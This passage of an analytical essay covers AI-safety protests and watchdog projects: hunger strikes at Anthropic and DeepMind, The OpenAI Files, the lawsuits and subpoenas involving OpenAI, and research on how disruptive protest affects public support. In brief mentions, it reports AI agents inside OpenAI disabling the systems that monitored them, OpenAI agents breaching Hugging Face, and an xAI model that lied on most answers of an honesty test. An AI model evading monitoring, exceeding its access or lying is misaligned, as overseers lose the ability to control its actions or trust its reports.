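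The match in wording can prove little about whether the fast was behind the exchange. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before hearing the question someone gives a 20% chance that it was, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a question of this kind was 80% likely if the fast was behind the exchange and 40% likely if it wasn't. Hearing the question then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a chance of about 33%. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would take further evidence that was eight times as likely if the fast was responsible as if it wasn't. An email in which Chang's producer mentioned the strikers would be strong enough, and Chang's own account of why she asked might be too.

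On the evidence so far, Hassabis would probably have given Chang the same answer to the same question if nobody had fasted, but it is much less certain that she would have asked it. Trazzi made a smaller claim before the interview. In the post announcing his documentary, he cited the press coverage and support from DeepMind employees but did not mention any answer from Hassabis.

Hassabis went further in July 2026, when he called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. Trazzi's proposed pause, by contrast, depends only on rivals agreeing. Semafor linked Hassabis's proposal to "Plan A", in which influential researchers set out international collaboration and a coordinated delay. That plan is a much more likely source for the proposal than a hunger strike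 ten months earlier. It is also hard to attribute Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development to the hunger strike, because the essay followed that summer's breach at Hugging Face.

The one easily traced effect of Reichstadter's fast was on other protesters. Trazzi said in his opening statement that he was there to support Reichstadter, and Sheremet said in his that he had joined Trazzi. When Waite asked whether more people might put their bodies at risk this way, Trazzi answered, "That's the goal". Six months later he led a march to ask every chief executive for the promise he had first requested from Hassabis. Futurism, reporting on that march, wrote that Reichstadter's fast had failed to pause the development of Claude.

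## Watchdog projects that document leaders' conduct

The hunger strikers asked Amodei and Hassabis for a few sentences and got none during their fasts. A watchdog project can work without a reply from executives. Its staff collect what executives and their companies have said, signed and promised, compare it with what happened later, and publish the result for people with powers that protesters lack. A journalist can press the company for comment, a regulator can demand internal documents, and a court can put a chief executive under oath.

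A dossier also stays useful longer than a protest. Reporters lose interest in a hunger strike after a few weeks, but a lawyer may find a use for an old promise years later. Readers may mistake a thick file for proof, but an allegation that ten newspapers got from the same person still has only one source. Sworn testimony deserves more weight because a witness who lies can go to prison, though an honest witness may be mistaken or may be repeating what someone else said. A claim is established only when the company admits it, a document proves it or a court finds it true.

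### The OpenAI Files

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project spent about a year gathering public information on OpenAI and a month writing it up. On 18 June 2025, his group and the Tech Oversight Project published the result as *The OpenAI Files* (2025), an interactive website of more than 50 pages. Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* reports that the material came from corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports. The press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), cites more than 200 sources and mentions testimony from dozens of former employees. Much of that testimony comes from interviews, posts and open letters rather than sworn statements.

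The two groups sorted their concerns into four areas: OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

The restructuring concerned who would profit if OpenAI succeeded. When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019, it limited investors' returns to at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, so if the stake grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. By 2025 OpenAI planned to drop the caps because investors had made their funding conditional on changes to its structure.

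If OpenAI had only ordinary success, the nonprofit would lose little from this. Even with a 100-fold cap, someone who invested at OpenAI's $300 billion valuation would have reached the limit only when the company was worth about $30 trillion, although later investors had lower caps. But OpenAI had designed the caps for extraordinary success, in which one company automates most human work and collects the proceeds.

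On safety, the groups quoted Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on keeping AI systems under control. He wrote when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The groups also reproduced a May 2024 Vox report about agreements departing employees had to sign. Anyone who refused, or who later criticised the company, could lose equity worth millions of dollars.

The section on conflicts of interest includes the groups' best guess at Altman's investments. Field's examples include the payments company Stripe, the fusion company Helion Energy and Reddit, all of which had some overlapping business with OpenAI. This overlap is a conflict of interest because Altman might profit from a decision OpenAI makes, but it doesn't show that he steered any decision for his own benefit. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, did accuse him of "self-dealing" in the press release.

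The claims about Altman's integrity come mainly from people who had worked with him. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly said she wasn't comfortable about "Sam leading us to AGI". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, reportedly said Altman wasn't the person who should have "the finger on the button". Both remarks came from an article in The Atlantic a month earlier. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, added that Dario and Daniela Amodei describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse" in a book by Karen Hao, who wrote the Atlantic article. Relying on Dario Amodei's account is awkward for the campaigners, since he runs Altman's main competitor and is a target of their protests himself.

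Nolan and Field both noted that most of this had already appeared in the press. Johnston called the work an "archival project" and told Field that readers should draw their own conclusions. The website presented the material without a verdict, but Haworth had already given hers in the press release, where she said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members".

The groups asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first, accept strong outside oversight, and vet its leaders carefully for integrity and conflicts of interest. They didn't ask for Altman's dismissal in their summary of these reforms. OpenAI declined to comment to Field and didn't respond to Nolan. The groups expected people to claim that a rival was behind the project, and said on the site that they had taken no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google, Meta or any other competitor.

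### Which claims have held up

| Claim | Where it came from | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meant to remove its profit caps | OpenAI's own announcements | Established; the caps went in October 2025 |
| Departing staff could lose equity for criticising OpenAI | An exit agreement seen by Vox | Established; OpenAI gave up the terms in May 2024 |
| Altman lied to directors | Former directors and executives | Alleged, with some sworn testimony in support; no court has ruled on it |
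| Altman used OpenAI to benefit his other investments | Disclosures and press reports | Overlaps partly documented; self-dealing alleged |
| OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Leike and other former staff | Insiders' opinion; California now alleges something similar in court |

The strongest example of documentation working is Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements, a year before Johnston's website existed. After Vox's first report, Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. His signature made the denial much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read the clause. OpenAI released former employees from the terms within days. Vox had found a specific wrong with identifiable victims, and OpenAI could easily put it right.

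Since the website appeared, evidence from elsewhere has supported the charge of lying. In a sworn deposition in Musk's lawsuit in the autumn of 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to get Altman dismissed, in which he alleged a "consistent pattern of lying". This is strong evidence of what Sutskever believed but weaker evidence of what Altman did, because some of Sutskever's examples came from Murati, including her account that Altman had set her and Daniela Amodei against each other.

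After The New Yorker investigated his honesty in 2026, Altman wrote that he wasn't proud of being "conflict-averse" or of "handling myself badly" in the dispute with his old board, according to Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks*. He didn't admit to lying, but he gave the kind of personal answer that Reichstadter had wanted from Amodei, and he did so after the magazine's reporters had found new witnesses.

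### Scoring companies against their promises

Other watchdog projects judge companies instead of leaders. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that by 10 February 2025 they would have policies for evaluating the most serious risks of their models. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

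A company's grade depends heavily on what the grader measures. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public disclosures against eight promises from 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The Future of Life Institute, which judges safety more broadly, gave OpenAI a C in July 2026 and ranked Anthropic first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also funds PauseAI, so companies with poor grades can point out that their grader pays for some of the protests.

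A company can satisfy a tracker of promises by keeping its promises or by weakening them. Anthropic weakened one in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. AI Lab Watch, a solo project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, avoids this problem by rating companies on the safety procedures he thinks they should have. But a company can dismiss his standard as one man's opinion, which it can't do with its own promises.

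xAI's record shows how much a tracker can achieve. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, credited the Midas Project with noticing that Musk's company had missed its own deadline for a finished safety policy. xAI published a fuller version that August, six months after the Seoul date. It now had a clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the rule didn't cover coding models.

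These details come from Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's tracking. Gallagher adds that a later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. The article calls this an honesty rate, but the score is within the limit only if 49% is the rate of lying.

Since January 2026, the trackers have been able to cite California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this law at least three times. The framework OpenAI adopted in May provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project could find no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and had evaluated the models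 under a different internal framework, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of Fortune's report.

Anyone can check whether the published documents contain the levels, but the state decides whether their absence breaks the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million. That is about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher says investors gave OpenAI earlier in the year.

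Watchdogs can check an executive's personal promises in the same way. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the access that employees have. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but judged that their access fell short of the pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. This comparison was possible because Altman had made the pledge publicly, under his own name and on a known date.

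### PauseAI and Google DeepMind's missing report

PauseAI combined documentation with protest in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a report on its safety testing, and published a short model card, a summary of a model's properties and tests, about three weeks later. Under the Seoul commitments, Google had promised to be open about its testing and about the role of governments and other outside bodies in it. On 30 June PauseAI staged a mock trial of the company outside its London office. In August TIME reported on an open letter, organised by PauseAI's British branch, in which politicians including the former defence secretary Des Browne accused Google of breaking its promise.

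They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their testing. The definition of deployment mattered because Google had labelled the March release "experimental", which left room to argue that the duty to report hadn't begun.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It also told TIME that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. The campaign thus obtained a useful disclosure, but Google did not admit fault. PauseAI cannot take credit for the model card, which appeared more than two months before the mock trial.

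The same dispute recurred in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the old ones applied, then added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations". A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that users had already had access to that model for seven days. If so, Google reported faster than in 2025 but still did not meet the politicians' request for reporting on the day of release.

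Neither *The OpenAI Files* nor the DeepMind campaign led to a correction as clear as the one Vox won over the exit agreements. The watchdogs' closest result is probably xAI's late policy, which xAI had also promised to two governments.

### The subpoenas

Documenting leaders' conduct takes fewer resources than a blockade and carries no risk of arrest, but OpenAI made it harder. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Musk. Johnston told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to, and what the group had told the employees. Futurism reported that insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project.

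*OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, recounts how a sheriff's deputy brought a request from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's involvement in Encode's founding and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. Encode had also supported the California bill SB 53, and Calvin waited until it had passed to tell his story in full.

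Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics, and that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure. Kwon's first point has some merit, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A company in a lawsuit with a billionaire rival may reasonably ask who funds the groups that agree with him.

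But OpenAI didn't need a list of former employees to ask about funding. Sources talk to a watchdog expecting that their old employer won't read the conversation, and some will stop talking once the employer subpoenas it, even if a judge later narrows the request. Johnston denied that Musk had anything to do with the website. The subpoena is among the few responses to Johnston's work traceable to OpenAI, which had declined to discuss the website's contents with reporters.

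### The attorneys general and the restructuring

State attorneys general supervise charities. Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, the attorneys general of both states could object to its restructuring plans. They were the readers best placed to act on Johnston's material. In October 2025 they allowed the restructuring to go ahead with conditions.

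The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors normally balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose, but OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to stay in California, and Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

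The two watchdogs got only part of what they had asked for. They wanted to keep the profit caps, but these were removed, although the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares. They wanted the mission to come first, and it does on safety questions but not on commercial ones. They got stronger oversight on paper. None of the main terms deals with Altman's honesty or his investments, the website's two most personal subjects.

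The dates make it unlikely that the website caused the review. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation that had lasted a year and a half, which puts its start in the spring of 2024. The inquiry was public by January 2025, when The Markup published *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

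In April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, in a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Less than a month later OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. But in a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent before 18 June, its lawyers told Bonta that the petition "advances serious misconceptions".

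The website could still have influenced the terms, since the officials negotiated for another four months. But they had other reasons to insist on safety. During their review, Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board about chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children and recent suicides that news reports had linked to such conversations. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes their argument that before OpenAI could benefit humanity, it had to make sure it did no harm. No draft, email or official's recollection linking Johnston's work to a particular term has come to light.

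Critics doubt that the terms will hold. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a report on the company's reply to the petition, drew the objection that no Delaware public benefit corporation has ever been held liable for neglecting its public mission. In 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI argued that Bonta's deal had failed to protect the nonprofit's mission or its billions of dollars. Coalition member Catherine Bracy asked in a statement published by the Economic Security Project whether OpenAI's recent conduct sounded like that of "a public-interest charity".

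### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it and Altman in 2024 for turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. His motives were open to question because his company competes with OpenAI. California's attorney general refused to join the suit in April 2025, saying he did not see how it served the public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

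The suit nevertheless forced people to answer questions about Altman under oath, which no watchdog could do. It led to Sutskever's deposition, and other witnesses testified about Altman's honesty at the trial in the spring of 2026. Until then, the charge that Altman had misled colleagues had rested largely on interviews and unnamed sources. Now some of the people who made the charge were speaking under penalty of perjury, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine them.

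Musk's claims failed in May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The fixed period for suing usually starts when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong, and OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company about five years before Musk went to court. The decision was about timing, so neither Altman's supporters nor campaigners can cite it as a finding on whether he broke a promise or lied to anyone.

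Johnston's work did not prompt the case, which was almost a year old when the website appeared. The plaintiff already had better access to evidence because his lawyers could demand OpenAI's internal messages.

### Later inquiries

Officials have since taken up several of the subjects on Johnston's list. On 8 May 2026, Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing and documents about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers (Comer 2026). His footnotes cite newspaper and news agency reporters. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project had raised the same subject eleven months earlier, but the press had covered it before they did.

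Florida's lawsuit goes further than any of the watchdogs' proposals. The Florida Attorney General wants a court to hold Altman "personally liable" for harm to Floridians, and alleges reckless and wilful conduct. If the state proved that, Altman would still face the consequences even if he left OpenAI.

California targeted OpenAI as a company when Bonta sued it on 16 November 2026 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

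Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Leike made much the same criticism in 2024, and Johnston repeated it in 2025. But the state has more recent evidence, much of which OpenAI published itself, including an October report that agents inside the company had disabled the systems monitoring them.

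The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. It does not name Altman. Its heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so officials have yet to answer the Midas Project's allegation about the missing risk levels.

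## How confrontation and personal blame affect public support

Most protesters need public sympathy, though a watchdog can manage without it if a prosecutor or judge reads its files. PauseAI needs voters to support politicians who seek a treaty, and a hunger striker needs onlookers to blame the executive who ignores him. Alexander and Leicht predicted that hostile campaigns would drive away allies of AI safety, while Stop AI's founders expected blockades to attract new ones. Social scientists have tested similar predictions, mostly on protests about climate change and animal farming.

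### How disruption affects support for the protesters

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about a protest and then said how much they supported the movement behind it. According to Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part. The paper defines a protest as extreme if observers see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both; examples include blocking a highway and vandalising property. Participants gave less support to movements that used extreme actions, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to the movement's central cause.

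The researchers explained the loss of support as a chain of reactions. Observers judged the extreme action immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the activists. They were then less inclined to see the movement's members as people like themselves, and people rarely support a group they don't identify with.

Activists lost sympathy even among people who shared their politics. Willer told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the consistency of this effect surprised him. Conservatives lost sympathy for anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic's entrance, and liberals lost sympathy for anti-Trump protesters who held up cars carrying his supporters. According to the school's account, people also tend to find inflammatory rhetoric immoral. If that's right, the crowd that chanted expletives about Altman and Amodei in July 2026 may have lost some of the sympathy a blockade would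 have, even though it didn't block anything.

Activists often don't expect this reaction. In a pilot study by the same researchers, all but seven of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally believed that it would increase popular support.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before collecting data, so that they can't choose their hypotheses afterwards.) Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and a control group provided a baseline. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon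 tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions.

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared public support for similar climate protests with different levels of confrontation. In June 2023, 1,698 people in Germany read an invented news report about activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the action was 8.0 when the activists demonstrated in a park beside the ministry and 5.9 when they blocked the street next to it. A third version, in which a driver also confronted the activists blocking the street, scored 5.6, which was not significantly different from the blockade alone. Support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three versions.

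The French participants turned against climate policies, but the German ones didn't turn against the protesters' demands. The German sample may explain part of this, because it consisted of volunteers, two thirds of them men, who leaned further left than the country as a whole. They may also have already formed their opinions, because another German group, Last Generation, had been blocking roads for some time. Nearly a quarter of those who read about the park later said, wrongly, that the activists had blocked the street. Willer and his colleagues likewise thought that extreme protest was unlikely to change opinions on a cause with a long history of moral debate.

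Most people have spent less time arguing about superintelligence than about abortion or climate change. Their views on it are probably easier to change, so the first impression AI campaigners make, good or bad, matters more.

### What moderate groups gain

Elmore fears that Stop AI will reduce support for PauseAI US, but the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", thought that radicals could also help moderates. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found evidence that radical action had helped the moderates. But the donations don't establish whether the radical action or the support for moderates came first. Activists may also turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already attracting money and attention.

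Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) used experiments to get around that problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Two of the three had also worked on *The activist's dilemma*. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, and described the second, a moderate group, in the same words to everyone. Any difference in ratings of the moderates therefore had to come from what participants had read about the first group.

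The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, and some advocated violence. The second experiment, on the climate, was preregistered and had 1,656 participants. Its radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

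Support for the moderate animal rights group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale when another group used radical tactics, and 5.01 when it didn't. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3 on a 100-point scale. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), which is less than the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Participants also said they were somewhat more willing to attend the moderate climate group's events or sign its petitions.

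In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Radical aims reduced the group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, but had no clear effect on support for the moderates. Stop AI has both radical tactics and radical aims. If the pattern holds for AI, its demand to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4 may reduce sympathy for it more than its blockades do, without helping PauseAI.

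The two American papers are compatible on the main point. *The activist's dilemma* concerns support for the protesters who block the road, while the later paper mostly concerns support for more moderate groups in the same movement. A blockade can reduce support for the group that stages it and increase support for the moderate groups, because they may seem sensible by comparison. The findings differ on whether the cause itself suffers, as the table shows.

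| Experiment | Participants | Support for the disruptive group or its action | Support for moderates or the wider movement | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 in six experiments | Fell | Not tested separately | Fell in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues | 1,116 and 1,656 | Fell | Rose slightly for moderates | No change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 in France | Fell | No gain for moderates; fewer willing to join the movement | Fell |
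| Joly and colleagues | 1,698 in Germany | Fell | No change | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues | 178 in Australia and 511 in Britain | Fell | No loss found | No loss found |

The last row comes from Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Participants in Nylund's study read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property.

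The moderates' gain is the least certain result in the table, since neither the French nor the German experiment reproduced it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their method may have favoured this result. Their participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. Someone who hears about a blockade and a lawful march months apart may remember only that AI protesters cause trouble. The researchers expected moderates to gain more if they publicly distanced themselves from the radicals, and to lose support if opponents convinced people that the two groups were the same.

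Leicht was referring to the second danger when he wrote about shared funders. PauseAI has done what it can about the first danger by expelling Stop AI's founders and condemning violence, but people can contrast the two groups only if they have heard of both.

A British study suggests that the effect can occur outside an experiment. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Within two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. However, the study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest. Those who noticed it may have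 been following climate news more closely that fortnight, and the news itself could have made them more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

### Publicity and time

James Ozden, one of Ostarek's co-authors, objects to the experiments for a different reason. He points out that *Feinberg et al., 2020* showed every participant a protest, whether moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, a polite march may get no coverage while a blockade makes the national news. Even if each person who hears about the blockade is less impressed, many more people hear about it.

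This argument works only if the more extreme protest still raises support. Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and raises support among them by 2 points, while a blockade reaches 500,000 and raises it by half a point. The blockade does more good in total (250,000 against 20,000, multiplying people by points). But if it lowers support by half a point, its larger audience makes the damage worse. Ozden's objection is therefore a good answer to an experiment that compares extreme protests only with moderate ones, but a poor answer to the French experiment, in which people who read about extreme protests ended up less supportive than a control group.

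Publicity may still matter more for AI campaigns than for climate campaigns, because people can't support a group or fear a danger they have never heard of. But coverage only helps if it includes the protesters' argument, and CBS News' report of Kaufmyn's conviction left it out.

Longer-term evidence is mixed. In Germany, support for the climate movement fell from 68% in 2021 to 34% two years later, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades*. Street blockades spread during those years, but so did worries about energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and two surveys can't separate their effects. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* cites a case study of the British group Animal Rising, in which the early backlash seemed to fade. Months after its protests, public attitudes to animals had improved and the group had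 more donations and sign-ups.

The public may also side with disruptive protesters if the state represses them violently, according to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*. Kaufmyn's week in jail drew sympathetic coverage, but a sentence passed after a jury trial is very different from violent repression. The German participants who read about a hostile driver did not view the activists more favorably.

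### Closed doors and hunger strikes

Joly and colleagues thought road blockades were so unpopular because drivers seem trapped in someone else's dispute with the government, and even people who agree with the activists' demands may side with the drivers. AI protesters have mostly avoided this. Since Stop AI moved its protests from the road to office doors, it has mostly inconvenienced employees of the companies it accuses.

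The public may therefore judge a blocked office less harshly than a blocked motorway. The French experiment gives this some support, since occupying an office building appears to have been the mildest of its three disruptive actions. Serving Altman with a subpoena on stage differed from blocking an office because it interrupted an audience's evening. However, the people who booed had come to hear Altman speak and were not representative of the public.

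If the explanation in *The activist's dilemma* is correct, hunger strikes should do even better, because a striker harms nobody else and observers have less reason to call the protest immoral. Joly and colleagues cite a 2019 laboratory study by Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch that fits this prediction. Participants read news stories about rebel groups, and those told that a group used demonstrations or hunger strikes thought better of it than those told nothing about its methods. Blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference.

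That result may overstate public support for the men who fasted outside Anthropic and DeepMind. Readers told only that a group is rebelling may assume that it uses guns, so a hunger strike would pleasantly surprise them. People don't expect a man with a chalkboard in San Francisco to use guns. They might compare him with someone who writes to a member of Congress, and think him unreasonable.

### Anger at a named person

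Activists choose whom to blame as well as how to protest, and research on punishment bears on that choice. People are known to give more to a particular victim than to "statistical" victims whom nobody has yet identified. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) tested whether the same holds for punishment. They found that people punished identified wrongdoers more severely than unidentified ones whose conduct was equally bad, and that anger accounted for the difference.

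This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners who put Altman's name on placards. A chant about "the AI industry" gives people no specific person to be angry with, and anger might hold a listener's interest longer than an explanation of competitive incentives would.

But Small and Loewenstein measured the punishment of an individual, and the law that campaigners want would mostly restrain people whom nobody has identified yet. A treaty on superintelligence has to bind Altman's successor, the founders of companies that don't exist, and officials in other countries. Participants felt less anger towards unidentified wrongdoers like these. Someone furious with Altman may be satisfied if OpenAI's board dismisses him, and then lose interest in the treaty.

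Research on charity gives campaigners another reason to doubt that anger at an executive will spread to the industry. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) found that donors who thought carefully about their tendency to favour a single identified victim gave less to that victim but no more to the many others in need. Sympathy for one person evidently didn't spread to the general problem, though anger may behave differently.

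In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared the effects of television news about individual cases with those of news about general conditions. In his experiments on poverty, viewers who saw reports about particular poor people tended to hold the poor responsible for their situation, while those who saw reports about poverty as a social condition were more likely to hold society or the government responsible. The effect varied by issue. By analogy, a report on Altman's honesty might lead people to ask for a more honest chief executive, while a report on the race between companies might lead them to ask for a law. The analogy is loose, because Altman has far more control over OpenAI than a poor person has over poverty.

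Later work has also made the punishment finding less certain. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a research plan published for review, describes the existing results as mixed. In some studies people treated an identified offender more harshly, and in others more leniently. Knowing someone's face and life story can make them easier to pity as well as easier to hate. The plan proposes that the direction of the effect depends on whether the punisher is the victim or a bystander. If so, a graphic designer who has lost her job to AI might react to Altman's name differently from a retired voter who has never used ChatGPT.

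Campaigners for criminal laws have often succeeded by drawing attention to specific people, usually victims. American legislatures, for example, named Megan's Law after a murdered child. Families whose children died after conversations with chatbots may do more for an AI law than any description of Altman.

### What Americans think of the executives

Most American voters who have an opinion of Altman already dislike him. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters about eight technology companies and eight executives, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy that published the survey, reports net ratings, the share of favourable answers minus the share of unfavourable ones. Altman scored −51 and Amodei −33. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did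 worst at −66, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best at −3.

The same voters viewed the companies more favourably. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had net ratings between −20 and −42, so Altman, at −51, was at least nine points less popular than OpenAI. This is the best evidence for campaigners that his name provokes a stronger reaction than his company's, but it doesn't show that their campaigns caused the difference. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by 20 points on average, yet gave all eight executives negative ratings. People seem to think less of executives than of the companies whose products they use, whether or not anyone has protested against those executives.

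A poll of younger people found the reverse, with more of them distrusting Amodei than Altman. CNBC and Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 in August 2026. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 75% didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, and Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026) puts the figure for Altman at 69%.

| Executive | Net rating among registered voters, May 2026 | Share of 18- to 34-year-olds who don't trust him on AI, August 2026 |
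|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | −3 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | −33 | 75% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | −51 | 69% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | −66 | 71% |

The difference may come from the questions as much as from age. In the second poll, 35% trusted Nadella and 65% didn't. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option, and someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have chosen "don't trust". The first poll used a net rating, which people without an opinion pull towards zero. Amodei is less famous than Altman, which would make him look better in the first poll and worse in the second.

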